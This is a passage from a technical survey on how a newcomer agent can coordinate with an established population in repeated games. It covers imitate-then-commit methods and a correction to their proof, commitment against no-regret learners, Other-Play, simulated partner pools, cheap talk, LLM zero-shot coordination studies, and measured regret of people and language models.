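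Even with independent types, the guarantee holds only on average over the newcomer's possible types. In the version of the surgeons' game where Fast/Fast is worth 8 to two experienced surgeons, an experienced partner's benchmark is 8 with an experienced newcomer and 7 with an inexperienced one. If an experienced newcomer passes for a beginner, the partner gets 1 less than its benchmark per operation. If a beginner passes for experienced, the partner gets 1 more, and the two errors cancel out. They don't cancel out if the designer deploys only experienced newcomers. A newcomer who knows its own type can avoid both problems by copying only members of that type, as the 2024 version does.

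### A gap in the proof

The proof has to show that the partner does well after the opening, but consistency limits only the partner's regret over the whole game. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their appendix, but then assume that the partner's regret is also small over the later stages alone, which does not follow from consistency.

Let V be the average payoff from the partner's best reply to the commitment. Let C be what the partner earned in the opening minus what that same reply would have earned there. With probability at least 1 − δ₀, consistency gives, apart from random variation in the newcomer's actions,

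$$\text{partner's payoff after the opening}\;\ge\;(T-\tilde T)\,V-\varepsilon_0T-C .$$

The proof leaves out C. If the opening repeats a single equilibrium without randomising, C is zero and the omission has no effect. If members take turns, though, C is positive, because no single action would have done as well as alternating. The partner then ends the opening with negative regret, so it can play badly for a long time before its total regret becomes noticeable.

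A population in a simple game shows that the omission matters. Both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. Two members playing together alternate between A/A and B/B. If a partner breaks this pattern, a member plays the opposite of the partner's last action until the member's total regret reaches zero, then switches to multiplicative weights. Members are perfectly compatible with one another and, over 10,000 stages, consistent with ε₀ = 0.022 and δ₀ = 0.01.

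Suppose a newcomer imitates them perfectly for 1,000 stages and then commits to A. The partner earns 1,000 in those stages. Always playing A or always playing B would have earned it 500, so its regret is −500, and it can then mismatch the newcomer about 500 times before its regret reaches zero. The altruistic regret is at least about 0.05 per stage, while the theorem's bound with unlimited data is 0.9 × 0.032, or just under 0.03.

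A bound that does follow from the two assumptions is

$$\delta(K)+\varepsilon_1+\delta_1+\varepsilon_0+\delta_0+\frac{\tilde T}{T}.$$

The factor in front of ε₀ and δ₀ is gone because the partner may save all of its permitted regret for the later stages. The new term covers C, which can't exceed T̃ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A term of this order is necessary because, if members rotate through ten equally good equilibria instead of two, C is 0.9T̃ and a partner can waste all of it.

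For a five-stage opening in a game of 1,000 stages, the correction is only 0.005. It matters more in short relationships, such as 100 operations with a 40-stage opening, where it is 0.4. In the printed version, a longer opening requires more data but otherwise lowers the bound slightly, whereas in the corrected version it can raise the bound even with unlimited data. The extra term would disappear if members kept their regret small over every stretch of the game, because gains from the opening could then not offset bad play later.

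### How long does the opening have to be?

A short opening requires the least data, but members must already be cooperating well when their payoffs are averaged over it, and any time they spend identifying each other lowers that average. If each member loses two units of payoff during a handshake and ε₁ is 0.05, the opening has to last at least 40 stages. By the formula for δ(K), two actions and 40 stages would require more than 10²⁶ episodes. Five-stage openings suit only populations whose members lose almost nothing while identifying each other. The surgeons might be such a population, since an experienced surgeon who begins cautiously with a beginner is already at the best equilibrium.

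The formula assumes that members might produce any history, whereas real populations may use only a few. In the wishing game from the previous section, members play a fixed ten-move code and state their wishes in the eleventh stage. There are two possible wishes and nobody randomises, so only four different games can occur. If all four are equally common, 30 recorded episodes have a more than 99.9% chance of including all of them. That is enough to imitate the first 100 stages, for which the formula gives about 10⁶⁶ episodes.

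The same example shows how the commitment can go wrong after perfect imitation. Suppose the code contains five A's and five B's, the partner wishes for A, and the newcomer has announced the same wish. In a 100-stage opening, both play A in 95 stages and B in five. The newcomer then commits to A with 95% probability and to B with 5%. One partner in 20 gets nothing for the rest of the game because the newcomer happened to pick a stage of the code in which both played B. The expected loss over 1,000 stages is about 50, compared with 500 for a newcomer without data and about five for another member. The theorem's guarantee still holds, because it covers only the average. A designer who looked at the recordings could avoid the problem by leaving the first 11 stages out of the counts.

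The algorithm also takes the opening length as given, and the theorem assumes that the designer has chosen one that works. If it is too short, the newcomer commits in the middle of a handshake. The recordings include the players' types, and therefore their payoffs, so for any proposed length the designer can count how many recorded pairs were already doing nearly as well as in an efficient equilibrium. With 10,000 recordings, the observed share is within about 0.016 of the true one with 99% probability. Finding a suitable length therefore takes far less data than the general bound requires for imitating an opening of that length. Choosing the length may be the best reason to record types, since the 2025 algorithm doesn't otherwise use them.

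The lower bound for populations that use a challenge and response shows that, in the worst case, the number of observations needed must grow exponentially. With imitate-then-commit, this number depends on the length of the opening instead of the whole game. That greatly reduces the observations needed if colleagues work out how to cooperate in their first few operations and then continue for hundreds more, but it helps little if they keep renegotiating.

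### The same lever in a leader's hands

Committing to a strategy and letting a learner adapt is a well-known way to exploit learners. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a leader maximising its own payoff. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it could earn by announcing a mixed strategy to a partner who then makes the best reply, with ties broken in the leader's favour. They prove that a leader who knows the payoffs can earn almost this much, provided the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions always equals or beats.

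In the game below, the leader's payoff comes first.

| Leader / learner | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top always earns the leader 1 more than Bottom, so the only equilibrium is Top/Left, where each player gets 1. But if the leader commits to playing each action half the time, the learner is indifferent between Left and Right, and Right would give the leader 2.5. Deng and colleagues break such ties by shifting the mix slightly. If the leader plays Bottom 60% of the time, the learner gets 0.6 from Right and 0.4 from Left. A learner with an average regret of at most 0.01 can then play Left in only about 5% of the stages, so the leader averages about 2.3.

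The learner ends up with about 0.6 instead of the 1 it gets in equilibrium. A newcomer using imitate-then-commit would have seen members play Top/Left, committed to Top and left its partner with 1. Both methods depend on the partner's consistency, but they differ in what the newcomer commits to. Loftin and colleagues say the newcomer tries to "coerce" its partner, which fairly describes both methods.

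Deng and colleagues show that a leader can do even better by changing its play over time in some games where the learner has at least three actions and uses a rule such as multiplicative weights. Changing its play doesn't help if the learner has only two actions, if the payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner keeps its swap regret small. Swap regret is the stricter measure from the previous section, based on replacing one action with another.

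Which learning rule should a population use to protect itself? In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) compare rules by how well the learner does against leaders with different goals. They find that in some games another rule does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every leader and much better against some, but that no rule beats a rule with small swap regret in this way. However, they also cite settings involving contracts where both sides gain when the learner is open to manipulation.

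*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to efficiently compute the best no-regret rule for a learner who knows only how likely each possible opponent is. Under this rule, the learner offers each type of opponent a particular pattern of play and switches to a rule with small swap regret if the opponent deviates. This closely resembles the handshake population, whose members play an agreed equilibrium and have a safe rule to fall back on. So members of a population could have good reason to behave this way even if they did not want to exclude strangers. The important difference is that these opponents, unlike a newcomer, know the learner's rule in advance.

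Commitment is also less reliable with more than one partner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners want to match each other and the leader has only one action. The learners can match in two ways, one worth 1 to the leader and the other worth nothing. If they settle on the second, neither has any regret and the leader can do nothing about it. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee, based on the worst pattern that such learners might settle into. Similarly, even if an assistant to two surgeons made the right commitment, the surgeons might remain in a poor equilibrium with each other.

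Most of this research assumes that the leader knows the learner's payoffs. The leader can then find the best fixed commitment by solving just a few small linear programs, as *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* explains. If the payoffs are unknown, the leader can experiment first and then commit, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues show that this still earns the leader nearly its Stackelberg value if the experiments take up a small enough part of the game.

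For example, they show this is possible for a class of rules that includes a version of multiplicative weights, provided that the leader knows the rule's settings. In multiplicative weights itself, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions changes after each stage by the learning rate times the difference between their payoffs. A leader who sees these probabilities can therefore calculate the payoff differences. In Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' model, the newcomer sees only actions, so it would need many observations to estimate the probabilities.

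Payoff differences are enough for a selfish leader, but an assistant may not be able to infer from them what its partner wants, as the type-hiding games showed. It can infer this from recordings of a compatible population, because the members have found out what their partners want and acted on it.

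## What else could a newcomer rely on when it has no such observations?

A designer without recordings has to assume more about the partners than consistency and compatibility. The wishing game with two announcement conventions is a good test of such assumptions because its partners are trying to help. They announce their wishes openly, and the newcomer fails only because the same opening is a request for A in one population and for B in the other.

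### Ignoring arbitrary labels

Hu and colleagues used their ten-lever problem to motivate a training method called Other-Play, which tries to rule out arbitrary choices. It relies on the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling the actions that leave the payoffs unchanged. During training, it relabels each agent's strategy at random and looks for the pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) with the best average score J:

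$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi_1),\phi_2(\pi_2))\big],$$

where φ₁ and φ₂ are independent random symmetries. A strategy of always pulling the third lever becomes a random choice among the nine levers worth 1. The lever worth 0.9 has no counterpart, so relabelling leaves it alone and Other-Play settles on it.

This advice is meant for all designers to follow, but the newcomer's partners may not have followed it. If members of a population always pull the third lever out of habit, an agent trained with Other-Play pulls the 0.9 lever and scores nothing. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best reply to a mixture of such habits is to pick one of the nine levers at random.

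Even two agents that both use Other-Play can fail to coordinate. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, two agents choose between two levers twice. They score 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first choice. If they match in the first round, which is a matter of luck, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Both plans are equally good under Other-Play, with an average total score of 0.5. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch in the second round after matching in the first, so their average total is −0.5.

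Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several strategies, scores them with a neural network generated from an agreed random seed, and keeps the highest-scoring one. They prove that this is optimal when designers share an algorithm but each receives the game with shuffled labels. But they consider it a poor answer to the original question, because an agreed random seed is itself an arbitrary convention. They would rather let designers share only high-level ideas, but admit that the distinction between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

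The wishing game has the same kind of tie. Swapping A and B throughout, wishes included, leaves the game unchanged. Both announcement conventions fail this symmetry test, so designers who all followed Other-Play would avoid them. They might instead have each player announce a wish by playing the action it wants, but playing the action it *doesn't* want is just as symmetric. Most people would find the first more natural, but that fact about people can't be derived from symmetry alone.

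When players' interests conflict, symmetry can also lower their payoffs. Treutlein and colleagues define their version of Other-Play only for games with common payoffs. In a single round of Chicken, where the two players are interchangeable, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is the mixed one. Each player averages 4/3 in that equilibrium, compared with 2.5 from taking turns.

### Practising with simulated partners

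A designer can expose the newcomer to many arbitrary conventions instead of asking everyone to avoid them. Population-based training builds a pool of simulated partners, then trains the newcomer to do well with the whole pool. In one version, Fictitious Co-Play, the pool contains agents from many separate training runs, including copies saved early and midway in training, so partners differ in both skill and habits.

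Training with a varied pool of partners is no use if the newcomer responds to them all in the same way. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) show this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and plays one of four actions. Bob sees her action and either guesses the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or bails out and scores 0. He then learns the true number. There are 24 possible codes in which Alice gives each number its own action. With an Alice who uses one of these, a Bob who remembers what each action has meant and bails out when unsure averages about 13 points. But a single Bob trained with a large pool of Alices tends to settle for one fixed compromise, because learning to adapt is harder.

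Ni and colleagues avoid this by grouping simulated partners that cooperate well with one another and training a specialist for each group. During play, a separate network infers what the partner intends and picks the specialist. This method did about as well as a single agent when the pool of partners was small, and better as the pool grew.

Another method makes the pool more varied. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise simulated partners for entering certain states of the game, so that the partners learn different ways of completing the task. In one test, four agents have to reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 and 236, and those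 trained by state blocking scored 982 and 957. But the agents from other runs were trained by the same method, so they had also practised with a variety of partners, and members of an established population may be much less accommodating.

Simulation helps when payoffs are private because the designer chooses the simulated partners' payoffs. Training can therefore reward the newcomer for its partner's success, which it couldn't observe in deployment. The newcomer may learn, for example, that partners who hesitate usually want to slow down.

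But the newcomer can only adapt to differences it can detect in time. Bob can decode Alice's signals because he sees the true number after every round, but in the wishing game the newcomer never sees whether it granted the wish. If half the simulated partners use one announcement convention and half use the other, the newcomer can do no better than chance, however much it practices. Practicing with every possible secret code doesn't help either, because the newcomer can't tell which code its next partner uses until it is too late.

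The designer could train the newcomer with partners who repeat a request when it fails. The newcomer would then learn to try the other action, and would do well with any real partner who behaves the same way. But the choice of training partners is a guess about what real partners are like, and training doesn't test that guess.

### Partners who forget mistakes

A newcomer that can't predict its partner could experiment, provided that a failed experiment does no lasting damage. This was the idea behind targeted learning, in which a learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as possible against a given class of partners. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) lets the designer choose this class. The original algorithm from 2004 covered partners whose behaviour never changes. *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded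 Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) extended the guarantee to partners who adapt but remember only a limited part of the past.

If the partner has limited memory, the newcomer has only a finite number of situations to learn about. If each player has two actions and the partner reacts only to the last three stages, there are 4³ = 64. The newcomer can return to each situation, see how the partner responds and plan accordingly, and a mistake stops mattering after three stages. But the number of situations grows quickly, reaching a million if each player has ten actions.

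De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, ask for something weaker than a fixed memory. They call a partner flexible if each of the newcomer's candidate strategies has a definite long-run payoff that doesn't depend on what happened before, and if its average payoff approaches that value at some minimum speed. Their algorithm tests the candidates in phases:

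1. In phase i, it picks a candidate at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise it picks the one with the best average payoff so far.
2. It follows a candidate for one stage the first time it picks it, two stages the second time, and so on.
3. It updates that candidate's average with the payoffs it actually received.

Because the trials grow longer, they can capture how a partner reacts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner might play tit-for-tat while the candidates are always defecting and always cooperating. Defecting against a partner who is currently cooperating earns 3 in the first stage and 1 in each later one. Cooperating with a partner who is currently defecting earns 0 in the first stage and 2 in each later one. Defection therefore earns more in a one-stage trial, the two tie at an average of 1.5 over four stages, and cooperation earns more in any longer trial. De Farias and Megiddo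 prove that, against a flexible partner, the algorithm's long-run average is at least as high as the best candidate's.

They also show why some such assumption is necessary, using a guessing game with a secret string similar to the secret codes in Loftin and colleagues' later work. If a player's first s moves match the string, the opponent lets it win every later round. Otherwise, the opponent plays randomly forever. One of the candidate strategies contains the right string, but the player has only one chance to choose it.

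As Loftin and Oliehoek showed, even fictitious play isn't flexible, because it takes longer and longer to adapt. But a consistent partner can be flexible. For example, a partner with two actions could restart multiplicative weights every 1,000 stages. Its expected regret would stay below 0.02 per stage, and nothing that happened before the last restart would affect its behaviour.

None of this helps when the partner's wishes are hidden. In the earlier proof that consistency is not enough, the partner always plays B, whatever it wants, so no partner could be more flexible or need less memory. A newcomer can learn this behaviour completely and still not know which action to choose, because these algorithms learn from the newcomer's own payoffs.

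The newcomer could instead rely on the partner's payoffs, if it could observe them. If a surgeon honestly rated each operation, for example, an assistant with ten possible actions could try each once and then repeat the one with the highest rating. It would find the best action in ten operations, provided the rating depends only on the assistant's action.

### Talking to the partner

The simplest source of such ratings is the partner, if the two can talk. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, measured how much talking helps people and machines whose interests partly conflict. They first compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player, two-action games. S++ was among the best on every measure, while several regret-minimising algorithms did poorly. Yet when S++ played four games with people, the pairs reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds,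 and pairs of people also had trouble cooperating.

The researchers then added cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new algorithm, S#, chooses among a set of strategies, some of which offer the partner a particular split and punish deviations. It considers only strategies that might meet its current payoff target, and lowers that target if its earnings fall short. Among these, it favors those that fit the partner's latest proposal. Its messages describe the strategy it is following, so its actions usually match them.

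In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game without knowing who their partner was. Cheap talk doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether a person was paired with another person or with S#. Two copies of S# did better still. Crandall and colleagues attribute this gap to people who stopped cooperating after it was working, which almost always lost them money or points, and to people who broke promises. Many people did the first, and a sizeable number did the second. They estimate that if people had done neither, pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S#.

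This is encouraging for games with conflict, but nobody's payoffs were private, and S# used both players' payoffs to work out its strategies. The players chose their messages from a fixed list that both understood. These messages helped them agree on a plan, whereas a newcomer in the wishing game needs to find out what its partner wants.

A newcomer could rely on a single word from its partner, if the partner answers truthfully in a language they share. Neither consistency nor compatibility requires the partner to do this, but a partner that cares about its own payoff has good reason to. An assistant with no interests of its own will do what the partner says it wants, so lying would only hurt the partner.

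A partner's honesty is harder to count on when the newcomer represents somebody else. Suppose that playing A helps the partner but lowers the client's payoff by 2, and the newcomer would accept this only for partners who badly need A. Every partner then has a reason to claim this need. Altruistic regret would not capture the problem, because a successful lie makes the partner better off.

### Why it isn't enough that good equilibria exist

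Economists have studied how players can keep each other honest. Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), in *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, consider players who don't know their own payoffs at first. For example, two firms enter a new market and repeatedly set prices. Each sees both prices but only its own sales, which are a noisy sign of how profitable the market is. A high price is profitable only if the market is good and the other firm also charges a high price, so a firm might want to mislead its rival about what it has seen.

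Sugaya and Yamamoto prove that, under certain conditions, very patient players have equilibria in which they learn the truth and get efficient payoffs. Their construction divides the game into long blocks:

1. The first firm studies its sales for many periods and draws a conclusion about the market. Then the second firm does the same.
2. Each firm reports its conclusion through its next action.
3. They spend most of the block playing the outcome that suits the reports and their current plans to reward or punish each other.
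4. At the end, they reveal their detailed observations, again through their actions, and adjust the punishments for the next block.

A firm can catch a rival's lies because their sales are correlated, so a false report will tend to look implausible. This check works when both players have evidence about the same market. It would not work for personal wishes drawn independently, because one surgeon's preferences would give no information about another's. Sugaya and Yamamoto note that independent signals are useless for detecting a false report.

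Even if a similar result held for private wishes, it would not tell a newcomer what to do. Under the theorem, players can sustain *any* feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the others could hold it to. These include efficient payoffs that favour either side and many inefficient ones. In Chicken, for example, patient players could take turns at daring, or one could dare twice as often as the other.

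The reports add another choice, because the firms could use a high price to mean "good market" and a low price to mean "bad market", or the other way round. Each code works for firms that share it, just like the two announcement conventions. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that fit together, but a newcomer's strategy from one equilibrium may not fit its partners' strategies from another. The partners may even punish the newcomer for reports it never meant to make.

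### Shared background knowledge

People often guess a stranger's conventions correctly because they grew up with similar ones. Different large language models (LLMs) have learned from much of the same text, so they might be able to do this too. Two 2026 studies with some of the same researchers got very different results.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine very small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, neither of which affects the score, or she can remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which subtracts 5 points. She can also end the game for a gain of 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for a gain of 0.5.

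If "light on" means cat to both Alice and Bob, they get 10, but it could equally mean dog. If Bob always guesses and shares Alice's convention with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average. That beats the safe 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 75%.

Models often took the gamble anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean cat, even though it acknowledged in its written reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2 decided that "light on" naturally meant dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, although it had no consistent convention to rely on. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

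The way options were labeled could help or hurt coordination. Models that wrote their strategies as computer code often relied on alphabetical order, which worked almost perfectly in one game. But alphabetical order can change with the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English while "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German. In another game, the models had to choose between a lever worth slightly more than the others and a lever marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 always chose the arrow and Gemini 3 Pro always chose the higher payoff, although either choice would have worked if both had made it.

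Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a shared "coordination-friendly definition", a short text of general principles. Their handwritten version includes the principle of avoiding any signal that could just as well have had the opposite meaning. With this text in the prompt, models reliably removed the wall, and failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The definition helped much less when models wrote code. It could also make agents too cautious, so they took a safe option in games where they could have built a convention as they played. Like Other-Play, it relies on designers agreeing in advance.

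In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) used newer models and let them test their work. Each model had two hours to write a program for a cooperative game, test it with copies of itself and revise it. Each model was told to make its program cooperate well with independently written programs, but it never saw any of them. Every run started afresh with a differently worded prompt.

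The main test was Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together in kitchens with different layouts. The table shows average cross-play scores between separate runs of the same method.

| Layout | State-augmented self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Best coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 47 | 1 | 197 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 60 | 62 | 13 | 211 |
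| Grounded Coordination Simple | −17 | 4 | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −16 | −9 | 6 | 150 |
| Test-time Simple | −55 | −3 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | −12 | −11 | 23 | 218 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, coding agents again had the best cross-play scores. In the version with nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.3, while Other-Play scored 4.8.

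Memorised solutions probably don't explain this. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts, and the agents also did well on two new ones. Testing and revising seems to have mattered a great deal, since Chirra and colleagues found it essential for consistently high cross-play, and the programs in the earlier study came from a single attempt. Better models also helped, but Hayler and colleagues got mixed results when they tried newer models on the cat-and-dog game, where GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. The games also differ in that Alice and Bob have one chance to understand each other through the light, whereas two cooks can watch each other and adjust.

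High cross-play between runs of one method is weak evidence of how an agent will do in somebody else's population. In Hanabi, a card game in which players depend on one another's hints, one earlier method scored 24.4 out of 25 across its own training runs, but only 4.4 with a program that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with that program, and 20.3 after reading a description of the conventions. The program scores 21.1 with itself. If members of a population have written down what they do, a newcomer that can read may therefore not need thousands of recorded games.

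In both studies, the agents share a single reward, so each knows what its partner wants. Neither result conflicts with the theorem that consistency and compatibility are not enough, because the theorem depends on the newcomer not knowing what its partner wants. The cat-and-dog game comes closest to the theorem's setting, because Alice knows something that Bob needs to know and the signal she can send without giving up reward is ambiguous. But she can always remove the wall, an option the wishing game lacks, and in a long relationship it would be worth giving up some reward once to do something similar.

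Background knowledge could still improve the newcomer's guesses about private wishes. A model trained on many texts about surgery may have learned that experienced surgeons usually like to work fast. If it guesses right for 90% of partners in the wishing game, the average loss falls from 0.5 per stage to 0.1. The other 10%, who want something unusual, lose the full amount at every stage unless they can make themselves understood.

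## Do people and AI agents behave as the model assumes?

No experiment can fully confirm that an agent is consistent, because the definition covers every partner the agent could meet. Researchers can measure regret only against the partners the agent met. High regret against any of them is evidence against the assumption, while low regret is weaker evidence for it.

### How much regret do people have?

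In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) had 120 people bid for advertising positions in groups of five. A new auction ran every second for 25 minutes, 1,500 in all, and players could change their bids at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each player a private value per click from five levels between 21 and 45 coins.

Over the last 750 auctions, players earned 10–20% less than their best fixed bid would have earned, depending on the auction's rules. The averages hide a large difference between players. Those with the highest value lost less than 6%, and those with the lowest lost more than 50%. Because the values were random, differences in ability can't explain this. The low-value players would have done best to accept poor positions, but they kept bidding too much in an attempt to win better ones. (In coins the gap was smaller, since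 they had less to earn.)

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) followed nine advertisers' accounts on Microsoft's search engine Bing for a week. They chose accounts that changed their bids so often that software was probably doing it. About 30% of the accounts' listings had almost no regret. The rest were spread roughly evenly between losing nothing and losing 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, which works out at an average loss of about 14% across all listings. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers didn't know what a click was worth to each advertiser and used whichever value made that advertiser's regret smallest.

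Commuters lose a similar share of their time, by a different measure. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used sensors to track 15,875 students in Singapore for up to four days. They compared each student's trip to school with the fastest trip from the same neighbourhood to the same school, at about the same time and by the same means of transport. Excluding the fastest students, the median loss was 4 minutes 40 seconds, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. This measure differs from external regret because the fastest student could change from day to day, so no single route might have saved that much time. It also ignores faster routes that no student took.

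People did much better in a simple laboratory game by Rapoport and colleagues (2009), whose figures Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) report in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. Eighteen people chose among three routes in each of 40 rounds, and one route was the best choice whatever the other players did. On average, 14.8 of the 18 took it. Their average regret, calculated from the game's cost formulas, was roughly 2% of the travel cost.

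Another test of the assumption is whether it helps predict what people do. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020), Noti and Syrgkanis predicted bids on Bing better by assuming advertisers learn with low regret than by assuming they are always in equilibrium. Standard machine-learning forecasts did about as well while conditions stayed the same, but much worse when they changed.

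The assumption works better still if it allows for mistakes. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) assumes that people tend towards low regret but don't always minimise it, which gave more accurate estimates of their payoffs than assuming the least possible regret. Other models of imperfect players are competitive, though. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021), four behavioural equilibrium models had better hit rates on two-action games, while the quantal regret method had a smaller mean squared error.

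These methods estimate a player's private payoffs from their actions, as a newcomer would like to do, by finding the payoffs that would give those actions the least regret. Nisan and Noti could check the estimates because they had assigned the values themselves. The estimates were reasonable for high-value players and poor for low-value ones, so a newcomer that relied on this method would misjudge the partners who play with the most regret. As the type-hiding games showed, even a perfectly consistent partner's actions may not reveal how it wants the newcomer to behave.

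### Do language models have low regret?

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 the full history of what each action would have earned, and asked for the probability of choosing each action next. The tests included six standard games, repeated 20 times each, and 100 random games with three or four players. Regret usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round fell. GPT-4 often had less regret than standard no-regret algorithms.

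The improvement was slow over longer runs. In a 500-round test with random losses, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a standard algorithm. Doubling the length of the game would reduce GPT-4o's average regret by about 10% and the algorithm's by about 24%.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed against an opponent that reacted to them. After the model stated its probabilities, the opponent assigned a loss of 10 to the more probable action and 0 to the other. A model that always gives its preferred action a probability of 80% loses 8 per round on average, although one of the two actions must have an average loss of 5 or less. Multiplicative weights would keep the two probabilities close together and switch its preferred action as losses accumulated. It would lose only slightly more than 5 per round, and each action would also have an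 average loss of about 5, so its regret would be small. The models also failed when the action with the lower loss alternated between rounds with some random noise added, although GPT-4 had found the pattern without noise. In both cases, Park and colleagues could not reject the possibility that average regret would never fall.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may randomise better. But a model's regret also depends on how past rounds are described to it. Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o play the three-route game for 40 rounds and tested several ways of describing the earlier rounds.

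| Players | Average number on the best route, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full transcript with everyone's choices and its own payoffs | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, summary of the same information | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o, full transcript with only its own choices and regrets | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, summary of only its own choices and regrets | 17.7 |
| Multiplicative weights | 13.9 |
| People | 14.8 |

In a second game with only two routes, summaries reduced regret by a factor of four to five. But Park and colleagues found that summaries made GPT-4 do far worse on a sequence that alternated for a while and then stopped. So consistency depends on the whole system, including its prompt and memory. A developer may make a consistent agent inconsistent just by changing how it stores its past.

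Developers can also train for low regret directly. Park and colleagues did this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and the trained networks handled both cases in which GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret, a stricter standard, though only in a very simple network.

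*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that predict their opponent's next action and choose a near-best reply. Some sets of training data produce agents with high regret. But if the agent can use the whole history, there is always an almost identical set that produces low regret, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Building a consistent AI agent therefore seems feasible, and a developer could also just have the agent run multiplicative weights.

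### When cooperation counts as a mistake

Low regret did not make the players in the three-route game better off. When all 18 take the best route, each pays 360, but each would have paid only 300 if they had split evenly between the other two routes. This is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each driver gains by switching to the new road, but all of them are worse off when everyone switches.

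People often avoid this outcome when they meet repeatedly. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from laboratory experiments on prisoner's dilemmas in which players didn't know which round would be the last. People cooperated more when the threat of future punishment made cooperation an equilibrium, but cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was a good choice even for somebody quite unsure what the other player would do.

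External regret counts all this cooperation as error. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, somebody who cooperates in 60% of the rounds has an average regret of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever their total payoff. Some language models also incur regret by cooperating. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), copies of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large tended to cooperate more as a repeated prisoner's dilemma went on.

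Policy regret, which counts the partner's reactions, avoids this problem, and two tit-for-tat players have almost none. If agent i earns an average total of Uᵢ(π, π′) by playing strategy π against a partner's π′, its policy regret compared with fixed actions is

$$R_i^{\text{pol}}=\max_a U_i(a,\pi')-U_i(\pi,\pi'),$$

where a stands for playing the same action throughout. The partner's strategy stays the same, but its actions may change.

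Policy regret can also reveal mistakes that external regret does not capture. Two surgeons who both work at a Balanced pace get 6 each per operation and have no external regret. But suppose the second surgeon would have switched to Cautious if the first had been Cautious from the start. The first could then have got nearly 7 per operation, and so has a policy regret of almost 1.

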